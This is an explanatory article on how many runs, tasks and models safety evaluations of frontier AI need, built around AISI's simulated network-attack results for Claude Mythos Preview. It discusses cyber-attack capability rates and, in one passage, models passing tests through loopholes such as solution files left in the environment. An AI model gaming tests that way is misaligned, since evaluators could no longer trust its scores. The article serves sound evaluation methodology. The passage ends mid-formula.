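# How many runs, tasks and models a safety evaluation of frontier AI needs

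## What a count of runs can and cannot show

A safety evaluation tests whether, or how often, an AI model does something that bears on risk, such as breaking into a computer network or ignoring an instruction to stop. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, often let it try each one several times, and count the outcomes. Government institutes, independent testers and developers run these evaluations, and the counts inform decisions about releasing and safeguarding a model. The counts are often small because one attempt at a long task can be expensive.

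In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI had built. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and no model had finished it before. In May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

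The counts alone are much weaker evidence that the model got better at this attack than the apparent doubling in its performance suggests. Most of what follows is about how much weaker.

### Why the same model gives different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy example of a customer-support agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools as well as writing text. The agent looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with probability 0.20, asks a question with probability 0.14 and denies the request with probability 0.02. So about 36% of runs start with a move other than the most likely one.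 The runs then diverge further, because the first move determines what the agent sees next, and that changes every later probability.

A model can be very good at every part of a long task and still finish it only sometimes. This simplified example assumes, unrealistically, that the 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard, independent of one another and allow no second try. A model that passed each step 96.3% of the time would then finish the whole attack in about 30% of attempts, and one that passed each step 98.4% of the time would finish in about 60% (calculated). Real agents do retry, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

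Most software for running models has a setting called temperature, and at temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token. Commercial services still return varying answers at that setting, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports. Hydari and Iqbal repeat that company's explanation. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, the size of the batch affects how the hardware groups its sums, and differently grouped sums round differently. This changes the probabilities slightly, which occasionally changes which token is likeliest. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes more of the variation to rounding and low-level hardware routines, and adds that such shifts may affect results at higher temperatures too. On either explanation, an evaluator who uses a model through a provider can't rely on temperature zero to produce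 identical answers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes what they are measuring. At temperature zero, the results no longer reflect what users would see. On a true/false question with a one-token answer, a model that is right in 60% of runs at the ordinary setting becomes right every time at zero, and a model that is right in 40% of runs becomes wrong every time.

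Other variation comes from outside the model. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists randomness in the environment and in the evaluation procedure alongside sampling and hardware. In an attack simulation, a server may respond late or a tool may time out. When a second model grades the answers, it may give the same answer a different mark the second time.

### From a run to a conclusion

A *run* is one attempt by one model at one task. In each run of The Last Ones, a 32-step task, the model could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how many steps it completed. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. It completed all 32 in three of its ten runs, a *completion rate* of 30%.

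A *task* is one question, prompt or scenario, however long it takes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a single task whose 32 steps fall into 9 milestones. AISI's ten runs are therefore ten *repeats* of one task rather than ten tasks. They also cannot be counted as 320 separate tests of a step, because a run that stalls early gives little or no information about later steps.

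The *condition* is the version of the set-up, and the 30% completion rate applies to that version. AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The condition also includes the token budget. The model was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens.

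Both results here are for "Claude Mythos Preview", but a count of runs describes the checkpoint that AISI tested. A reader who knows only the product's name may attribute the count to the wrong checkpoint.

AISI wrote in April that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended enterprise systems on its own once somebody has gained access to the network. This conclusion depends on a judgement that such systems resemble the simulated one, which more runs of the same simulation would not test. AISI acknowledges that it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

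### The rate behind the count

If AISI could run the earlier version on The Last Ones indefinitely, the share of attempts that finished would settle at the true completion rate for this task under this condition. Ten runs give an estimate of 30%. The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to chance, between such an estimate and the true rate. For a yes-or-no outcome, Miller gives the standard formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent results. Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or 14.5 percentage points. For the newer version it is 15.5 points (calculated). Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

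A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for 3 of 10 gives about 2% to 58%. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, but ten runs is a small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this method with fewer than a few hundred data points.

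For a simple count, an exact 95% interval is available instead. For 3 finishes in 10 runs, its lower end is the rate at which three or more finishes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This interval is about 7% to 65%, and the interval for 6 of 10 is about 26% to 88% (calculated). Over repeated use, at least 95% of the intervals this method produces contain the true rate, but this does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

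In AISI's chart of steps completed, the shaded band around each model's line marks the lowest and highest run. It is not a confidence interval, though it looks like one. Adding runs can only widen the band, since each new run may set a new extreme, whereas a confidence interval tends to narrow. The number of runs on the chart also differs between models. Several older models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that, so the widths of their bands are not directly comparable with those of models that have 10 runs throughout.

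### Is the newer version better?

The two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. Intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the rates is clear, so it is better to test the difference directly.

Fisher's exact test does this by counting. The two versions made 20 attempts in total and finished 9. If they were equally able, each of the 167,960 ways of distributing 9 finishes over 20 attempts would be equally likely. In 62,120 of these, or 37%, the split between the versions is at least as lopsided as 3 against 6, in either direction, so the *p-value* is about 0.37 (calculated). Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant. Counting only splits that favour the newer version, on the grounds that it was always likelier to be better than worse, would halve the p-value to about 0.18, which is still well above 0.05.

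These counts don't show that there was no improvement either. The best single guess is still a rise of 30 points, with a rough 95% interval from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 72 (calculated). That range includes a modest decline, no change and a very large improvement. The p-value of 0.37 is the probability that equal versions would produce a gap at least this big, not the probability that the versions are equal.

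A *false positive* is a conclusion that the rate rose when it didn't. The conventional 0.05 threshold limits false positives to about one in twenty comparisons where there is no real difference. A *false negative* is a failure to detect a rise that did happen, and *power* is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten runs per version would give a significant result only about 12% of the time (calculated). If the earlier version had finished 3 of 10 runs, the newer one would have had to finish at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant. Because such a test would usually find no significant difference whether or not the model had improved, that result carries very little information.

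How many runs would have been enough? The usual formula for comparing two rates, with 5% false positives and 80% power, multiplies 7.85 by the sum of the two variances and divides by the square of the difference:

n = 7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 40 runs per version (calculated).

Fisher's test is stricter than the test assumed in the formula, so it needs closer to 50 runs. Even 40 runs of each version would use up to 4 billion tokens per version, because a single run can use up to 100 million.

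Turned round, the formula gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a design will pick up with the stated power. Starting from a true rate of 30%:

| Runs per version | Smallest rise detected with 80% power (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 53 points |
| 20 | about 40 points |
| 40 | about 30 points |
| 100 | about 19 points |
| 350 | about 10 points |

(The top row is generous. With the exact test, ten runs per version need a rise of about 65 points, from 30% to 95%.)

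The table follows the usual convention of allowing a 5% chance of reporting a false rise and a 20% chance of missing a real one (80% power). An evaluator asking whether a model has become more capable of attacking networks could reasonably want the chance of a miss to be the smaller of the two, which would change the number of runs needed.

The evidence for improvement goes beyond one pair of counts. The earlier version could not complete AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the earlier version very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the newer one well ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with that comparison. Together, these results make a real improvement likely, though most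 of the support comes from other tasks.

### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

If AISI ran each version a thousand times on The Last Ones, the one simulated network discussed so far, it would know the two completion rates to within about three percentage points but would learn nothing new about any other network. Repeated runs reduce *run-to-run noise*, the variation between attempts at the same task, but not *task-sampling noise*, which comes from having tested this task rather than others like it.

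The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions (*New Report*, summarising *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must allow for the choice of questions. In NIST's comparison, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both findings can be correct, because the first concerns only the questions in the test.

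The balance between the two kinds of noise varies from test to test. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about simple tables, and the other has arguments to judge as logically valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder for them than others. The logic problems differed less in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each one. Reducing the noise would therefore take more questions on the table test and more repeats on the logic test.

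Task-sampling noise, meaning how much results vary with the choice of tasks, can't be measured from The Last Ones alone, because it is a single task. The newer version's rate on Cooling Tower was half its rate on The Last Ones, which hints at such variation, but with ten runs on each, the gap could also be chance. Because there are only two ranges, AISI doesn't use them to estimate a general level of ability. It uses a suite of narrower tasks for that, and says the results hold for other tasks "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". To compute its error bands, AISI randomly redraws both the tasks and the runs a thousand times, so the bands reflect both sources of noise. Only six tasks in the suite take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI warns that a larger sample of long tasks could move the estimates up or down.

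### Four kinds of safety claim

How many runs are enough depends on what somebody wants to say with them, and AISI's two posts contain examples of four different claims.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, such as Mythos Preview finishing a 32-step network attack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments with AI institutes or similar bodies, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that models may score highly through loopholes in a test, for instance by finding solution files left in the testing environment. Checking the transcript of one successful run is therefore more useful here than ten further runs. Showing that a model cannot do something is far harder, because a model that fails all ten attempts may still have a substantial success rate. A model may also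 fail before it reaches the part of the task that tests the skill in question. When the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

One kind of claim is that the behaviour happens at a given rate, such as "Mythos Preview finishes the attack 30% of the time". If that figure comes from three successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. That is too wide to settle a decision that depends on whether the rate is above or below 50%.

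*It is more common in one condition or model than in another.* The 3 and the 6 alone do not establish this claim. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, finished none of its ten runs with the same budget. Mythos Preview's three finishes prove that it can do what no tested model had done before, but 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.21 (calculated), which is too high to show that it finishes more often than Opus 4.6. Comparing the average steps completed, 22 against 16, may be more informative because it takes into account how far every run got.

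*It rises with some property across models.* AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Each model is one data point in a trend like this, so thousands of extra runs would measure each model more precisely without adding any data points. AISI lists the small number of models among its uncertainties. When it left out each model in turn, the estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

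Official guidance doesn't say how to divide a budget among these needs. The International Network's document tells evaluators to run several trials per item, choose the number of items by power analysis where possible, and report standard errors or intervals, but it gives no figure for the number of trials or items. It also excludes interpreting results, testing agents, and testing how a model is inclined to behave, which together make up much of a safety evaluator's work.

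There are four competing views on how to make up for what a count of runs cannot show. The first is that evaluators should spend the budget on more tasks, because no number of repeats can make up for a narrow choice of tasks. The second is that they should repeat each task many times, because agents vary so much between attempts that the result of a single attempt is close to random. The third is that small samples need a statistical model with separate levels for runs, tasks and models, so that estimates based on few results can draw on the rest of the data. The fourth is that evaluators should concentrate runs where they are most likely to expose a rare failure, rather than estimate averages, because one such failure may do more harm than all the ordinary ones combined.

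## The view that more tasks matter most

An evaluator who can run a model 100 times might give it 100 tasks once each, ten tasks ten times each, or one task 100 times. People who favour the 100 tasks want a result that holds for other tasks of the same kind, and repeating a task gives little evidence of how the model would do on a new one.

Miller states this argument mathematically. He assumes that the tasks in a test are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of tasks that the test could have contained. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a plain-language post on his paper, calls this population the "question universe". The evaluator wants to know the model's average score over the whole population but has only its average over the tasks drawn.

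### What repeats can and cannot remove

Miller splits the score on task i into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the model's true average on that task, meaning the average over endless runs. For a pass-or-fail task, it is the true completion rate. The other part, ε_i, is the random variation in a single run, which averages out to zero. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is σ_i². For a pass-or-fail task, σ_i² equals x_i(1 − x_i), which is largest when the model passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails.

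The variance of the average score over the whole test is then

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

and its square root is the standard error. The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs on each.
- Var(x) is the variance of the true averages from task to task, which produces task-sampling noise.
- E[σ²] is the run-to-run variance, averaged over tasks.

More tasks shrink both terms, because n divides everything. More runs per task shrink only the second.

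Miller's example assumes that true completion rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12. The run-to-run variance for a task with completion rate x is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. With one run per task, run-to-run noise therefore makes up two thirds of the total variance, which is a favourable case for repeats. Two runs per task cut the total variance by 1/3, four by 1/2 and six by 5/9. No number of runs can cut it by more than 2/3, because repeats don't reduce the variance between tasks. At that limit, the standard error is about 42% lower than with one run per task (calculated).

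The same assumptions show what happens to the evaluator with 100 runs:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 5 | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | 29.2 points |

This ordering doesn't depend on the even spread. If the total number of runs is B, then n = B/K, and the variance becomes (K × Var(x) + E[σ²])/B. Raising K increases the variance unless all tasks are equally hard, in which case it makes no difference. So one run per task is always the best design for an evaluator who wants the average over the population and can get new tasks for free.

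Some tests don't need repeated runs to remove run-to-run noise. If the whole answer is one token, Miller recommends using the probability that the model gives to the correct token as the score, which has the same effect as infinitely many runs. This method doesn't work for an agent that reasons and acts over many steps.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Most evaluations compare two models, or one model under two conditions. When both attempt the same tasks, Miller advises evaluators to subtract one score from the other task by task and analyse the differences. This is a *paired comparison*. If both models find the same tasks hard, much of the variation in difficulty cancels. The variance that remains between tasks is

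ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

where A and B are the models and the covariance, Cov, measures how far their true averages rise and fall together. The gain costs nothing, but it depends on the models agreeing about which tasks are hard. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the difficulty that scenarios had in common across models explained a median of only 8% of the variation in scores, and some scenarios were much harder for one model than for another.

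The number of tasks follows from the same conventions as before, 5% false positives and 80% power. To keep false positives to 5%, the evaluator ignores any measured difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, that cut-off has to lie 0.84 standard errors below the true difference, δ, because measured differences scatter around δ. So δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing out the standard error and solving for n gives Miller's formula:

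n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances of the two models, and K_A and K_B are their runs per task. The bracketed term, when squared, is the 7.85 used in the calculation for The Last Ones.

Miller's first example assumes no run-to-run noise, as when the evaluator can read token probabilities. To detect a difference of 3 percentage points with ω² = 1/9, the evaluator needs n = 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 tasks. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

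This example contains a small error. Miller gets 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, but the formula for ω² then gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 tasks. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third (calculated). The assumption about run-to-run noise matters much more. With one pass-or-fail run per task and Miller's 1/6 for each model's run-to-run variance, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,900 tasks. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 10-point difference takes only about 350 (calculated). The advice to write 1,000 questions is therefore meant for evaluators who need to detect small differences.

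In the other example the test has a fixed 198 tasks, ω² is again 1/9, and each model's run-to-run variance is 1/6. Going from one run per task to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Ordinary rounding gives 13.3 and 7.6.) This large improvement is the best argument for repeats in Miller's paper, but it takes 1,980 runs of each model. About 610 different tasks, run once each, would do as well, and 1,980 different tasks would lower the minimum detectable effect to 4.2 points. With the original 198 tasks, no number of repeats would lower it below 6.6 points (calculated).

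### Counting the same evidence twice

All these formulas assume that n counts independent tasks, and many tests have fewer independent tasks than questions. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 school mathematics problems, each asked in several languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so the tenth question on that passage adds much less information than the first question on another.

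*Clustered standard errors*, a method that Miller takes from the social sciences, correct for this. For each pair of results from the same group, the evaluator multiplies their distances from the overall average. The evaluator then sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If results in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. If they are identical, each group counts as one observation.

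With Anthropic's models, Miller finds that the clustered standard error on DROP is 1.34 points, against 0.44 for the naive one, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio is 1.88 on MGSM and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give roughly the precision of 1,000 independent ones (calculated). The same could easily happen in a safety test whose writers produced 200 scenarios by changing the names and settings in 20.

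Repeated runs of the same task are the most closely related results, because they differ only by chance. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an analysis can go wrong when it treats them as independent. The paper tests whether a compressed version of a model, which is cheaper to run, has become less accurate. The test uses only the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds on such a task.

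Suppose the versions disagree on five tasks and the original wins four of them. Five fair coins show at least four heads with probability 6/32, so the p-value is 0.19, which is weak evidence. Now suppose the evaluator reruns everything at temperature zero and gets the same answers. The rerun adds no information, but an analysis that counts it as new evidence has 8 wins out of 10 and a p-value of 0.055. Three identical runs give 12 out of 15 and a p-value of 0.018, below the usual threshold, and ten give 40 out of 50 and about 0.00001 (calculated). Kübler and colleagues point out that identical reruns can make the p-value arbitrarily small as long as the original had any lead.

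Real repeats differ somewhat, so the damage is usually smaller. The temptation is strongest when a test has few questions. Kübler and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, was running each of the 30 questions in the mathematics test AIME25 ten times, which gives 300 results from only 30 questions.

The remedy is to average each task's runs into one score per version. The evaluator then randomly swaps the two versions' scores within each task, many thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. Kübler and colleagues applied this test to OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B with 24 runs per question. When they evaluated the unchanged model a second time, its score differed by about half a point (p = 0.76), so the test raised no false alarm. A version with a shorter limit on its context (the text it can take into account) scored 7 points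 lower, and the test clearly flagged the drop.

The paper by Kübler and colleagues also qualifies the case for more tasks. In a ten-run trial of one model on MMLU-Pro, a test of some 12,000 questions, nearly half the questions never changed outcome. When they dropped those questions, they kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original model and two compressed versions. A task that a model always passes or always fails is nearly useless for detecting a change in that model, and the evaluator would do better to drop it. However, dropping such tasks would distort an estimate of how often the model succeeds overall.

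### A measured ceiling on repeats

How much repeated runs can help depends on the ratio of the two noises. Miller made up the ratio in his example, but Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured it on one test in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They took the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and dropped one because responses were missing. They ran 16 models five times on each remaining problem with each of two differently worded prompts, and submitted all 15,840 programs to LeetCode's automatic judge.

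They define a *ceiling*, 1 + E[σ²]/Var(x), as the largest factor by which repeated runs can reduce the variance of a score. The ceiling is 3 in Miller's example. On the LeetCode problems, its median was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across the 14 models with consistent settings. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow a confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by only 23% for the model with the highest ceiling.

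The ceiling was low because the models were consistent. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that analyse data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same result in all three runs on 93% of tasks, and two other models did so on 78% to 79%. When most tasks behave like this, repeating a run usually tells the evaluator little new.

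Zhou and colleagues also show that pooling all 495 runs of a model (99 problems, five runs each) as if they were independent gives a confidence interval of the wrong width. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs, and pooling them gives a 95% interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide if the evaluator wants to generalize to new problems, and 4.1 points wide if the evaluator cares only about these 99. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true population score only 60% to 72% of the time.

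With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking of 16 models are too close to separate at the 95% level, including a pair that scored 63.6% and 59.6%. Running every problem a sixth time would hardly have helped to separate them.

For a test like this, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, then using the rest of the budget for new tasks. The pilot repeats tasks because a single run of each can't show how much of the noise comes from variation between runs and how much from differences between tasks. A model that passes half of its tasks when each is run once might pass the same half every time, or might have an even chance of passing each one.

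All of this comes from one test at a temperature of 0.3, lower than many evaluators use. A higher temperature or more tasks of middling difficulty would raise the ceiling. Each run was also a single attempt to write a program, with no tools and no chance to react to the result. Many safety evaluations test agents, which Zhou and colleagues say need separate treatment.

### How much of a test is enough

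In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used records of agent tests that others had already completed to study how early an evaluator could have stopped testing. The records came from two versions of SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software; AppWorld, where they operate simulated apps; and tau-bench, where they use tools while dealing with a customer.

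For each pair of agents, Huang shuffled the tasks at least 500 times and revealed only the first part of each shuffled list. A decision rule then either gave a verdict on whether one agent had beaten the other or left the comparison unresolved. The rule repeatedly resampled the revealed tasks and gave a verdict only if at least 95% of the resamples agreed. It also required every group of tasks, such as those from one software project, to appear roughly in proportion. Huang called a share of the tasks sufficient if wrong verdicts and verdicts without proper coverage each stayed within 5% and no more than 25% of comparisons remained unresolved.

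When the question was simply which agent scored higher, the sufficient shares were:

| Test | Tasks | Sufficient share |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | not reached at 95% |

Wrong verdicts were rarely the obstacle. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks were enough to meet the error target, but only because the rule left 94% of comparisons unresolved. Comparing agents with similar scores takes more tasks than comparing agents whose scores are far apart. When Huang tested instead whether one agent led by more than 5 points, 55% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite were enough, and 35% were enough for a lead of more than 10 points.

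The failure at 95% looks odd, since an evaluator who has seen 285 of 300 tasks knows nearly everything about the final result. The strict coverage requirement partly explains it. When Huang relaxed the requirement by one task per group, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough. The resampling probably contributes too, because it treats the tasks seen so far as a sample from an unlimited supply, regardless of how few remain. It therefore overstates the uncertainty in a prediction of the finished record, though not in a claim about tasks of the same kind.

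The order of the tasks mattered as well as their number. On tau-bench, Huang tried running the cheapest tasks first. The first quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but never covered the three subject areas properly. In four of the five comparisons where one agent really led by more than 5 points, an evaluator using only those tasks would have concluded that it did not.

Huang's results don't extend to future tasks, as he says, and they leave out run-to-run noise because he replays recorded outcomes. But they are evidence against any fixed rule for the number of tasks, since around 90 were enough on AppWorld and nearly 450 were needed on SWE-bench Verified (calculated).

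### Choosing the number of repeats

Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations that AISI helped to create, has turned Miller's argument into a working rule, described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). The evaluator picks 100 tasks at random, runs each ten times, and computes the average variance within tasks, E[σ²], and the variance of the task averages. The evaluator then chooses K, the number of runs per task, so that E[σ²]/K is much smaller than the variance of the task averages, since further repeats would then achieve very little.

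What counts as "much smaller" is a matter of judgement. If it means a tenth, Miller's example needs 20 runs per task and the LeetCode problems need about three (calculated). The pilot also takes a lot of compute. Its 1,000 runs could use up to 100 billion tokens at the limit AISI set for The Last Ones (calculated). Zhou and colleagues got a rough estimate of the ceiling from two or three runs on about 50 problems, though the error was large compared with the quantity they were estimating.

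A more basic limitation is that the rule assumes a fixed set of tasks. An evaluator can use it to decide when to stop repeating tasks, but not to judge whether the money would have been better spent on new tasks from the start. Abbas and colleagues also report that contributors often run only a random subset of the tasks, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the data, when they check a new evaluation against published results. In its guide for contributors, *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute asks at a minimum for a standard error with every average score.

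### When tasks are scarce

The obvious objection is that new safety tasks take work to make. Each scenario in *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents take a harmful route to a goal when a harmless one is available, needs a plausible task in a specialised field, a safe and an unsafe way of doing it, and working tools for both. Crowdsourcing is impractical because the work takes so much expertise. Many safety tests have only a few dozen scenarios, and advice to write a thousand doesn't help their developers much.

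Cost does change the answer, and Zhou and colleagues work out by how much. If a new task costs c_task and each run costs c_run, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

K = √( (E[σ²]/Var(x)) × (c_task/c_run) )

runs per task. On the LeetCode problems, repeats began to pay once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem were best when it cost about 88.

Suppose a scenario takes $500 of an expert's time to build. If a run costs $5, the formula gives about 14 runs per scenario with Miller's noise ratio and about five with the LeetCode ratio. If a run costs $100, as a long agent task might, it gives about three with Miller's ratio and one with the LeetCode ratio. A high cost per scenario therefore justifies more runs of each one, but expensive scenarios often have expensive runs too, which reduces the number worth doing.

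Even where repeating runs is sensible, it can reduce the error only so far. With 30 scenarios under Miller's assumptions, one run of each gives a standard error of 9.1 points, and unlimited repeats would bring it down to 5.3. The minimum detectable difference between two models would fall from about 34 points to about 17 (calculated, and only roughly right, because these formulas rely on a normal approximation that is unreliable for small samples). Halving it is worthwhile, but an evaluator who needs to detect a 10-point difference can't do so with those 30 scenarios, however many times they run them.

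The other reply is to make scenarios easier to produce. *PropensityBench* generates them with an automated pipeline, and people then review the whole set. This could increase the number of scenarios from dozens to hundreds or thousands. But if one pipeline generates them all from a few ideas, they may be correlated, like questions about one passage, and the evaluator should cluster the standard error by idea rather than by scenario.

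An evaluator could also limit the claim to these 30 scenarios. Var(x) then drops out of the formula, and repeats reduce all the remaining noise. That is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether an update has changed a model's behaviour on a fixed set of tests. But most people who commission a safety evaluation want to know what a model will do in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats every safety evaluation as an inference from the test to conditions the test did not include. A large enough sample is only one of three requirements for such an inference. The test inputs must also represent the inputs the model will receive in use, and a pass must be evidence of a general property rather than of having learned to pass.

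Miller assumes that inputs are drawn at random and are therefore representative, which is the weakest part of the case for more tasks. Experts write the safety scenarios they can think of and build, rather than drawing them at random from the situations a model will face. Even the LeetCode problems were just the most recent ones, and Zhou and colleagues call the population they are supposed to be drawn from an idealisation. If the writers of a test all overlook the same kind of situation, another thousand scenarios from them will shrink the standard error but still miss that situation. Money for new tasks is therefore better spent on scenarios that differ from the existing ones than on more variations of them.

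## The view that each task must be repeated

If an evaluation runs each task only once, the single pass or fail is a poor guide to how well the agent does a task on which it would often get the opposite result on a second attempt. The average over all tasks varies less, but it can still mislead an evaluator who compares two agents whose true scores are only a few points apart. People who want every task repeated think both problems are serious for agents.

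The main evidence for this view is an experiment in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model in two *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results. They tested each combination at the temperature the model's developers suggest and at zero, and repeated every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

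Many published scores come from a single *sweep*, which is one attempt at all 500 tasks. In each of the 12 set-ups, the best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one scaffold, although the set-up did not change.

Such ranges grow with the number of sweeps, so the standard deviation (the typical distance of one sweep from the average) is a better measure. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two sweeps of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time, and by 3 points or more about 16% of the time (calculated). As Bjarnason and colleagues point out, a new agent that beats its predecessor by 2 or 3 points in one sweep each may be no better.

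### How a few words change the outcome

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. The standard deviation was no lower at zero than at the suggested temperature for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and one pair's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at zero. Using zero also made one model perform much worse. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold.

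Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and recorded the first token at which the runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview in that scaffold, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature zero, both within about the first 1% of the run.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in Django, a web framework, work with Python's ordinary loops. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens, then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run guessed which file mattered and looked only there, while the second searched the whole directory. The different search results made the runs diverge further. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file, while the second fixed the bug.

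This explains how a trivial difference can decide an outcome, but not how often it does. Nearly all runs diverge early, even those that end with the same result, so early divergence alone can't explain why outcomes vary on some tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because differences have more time to build up. That is plausible, but they tested only one benchmark, and an agent with more time also has more chances to notice a mistake and recover.

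### At least once, or every time

Two measures describe what repeated attempts would achieve. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with true completion rate x, and attempts that don't affect one another, they are

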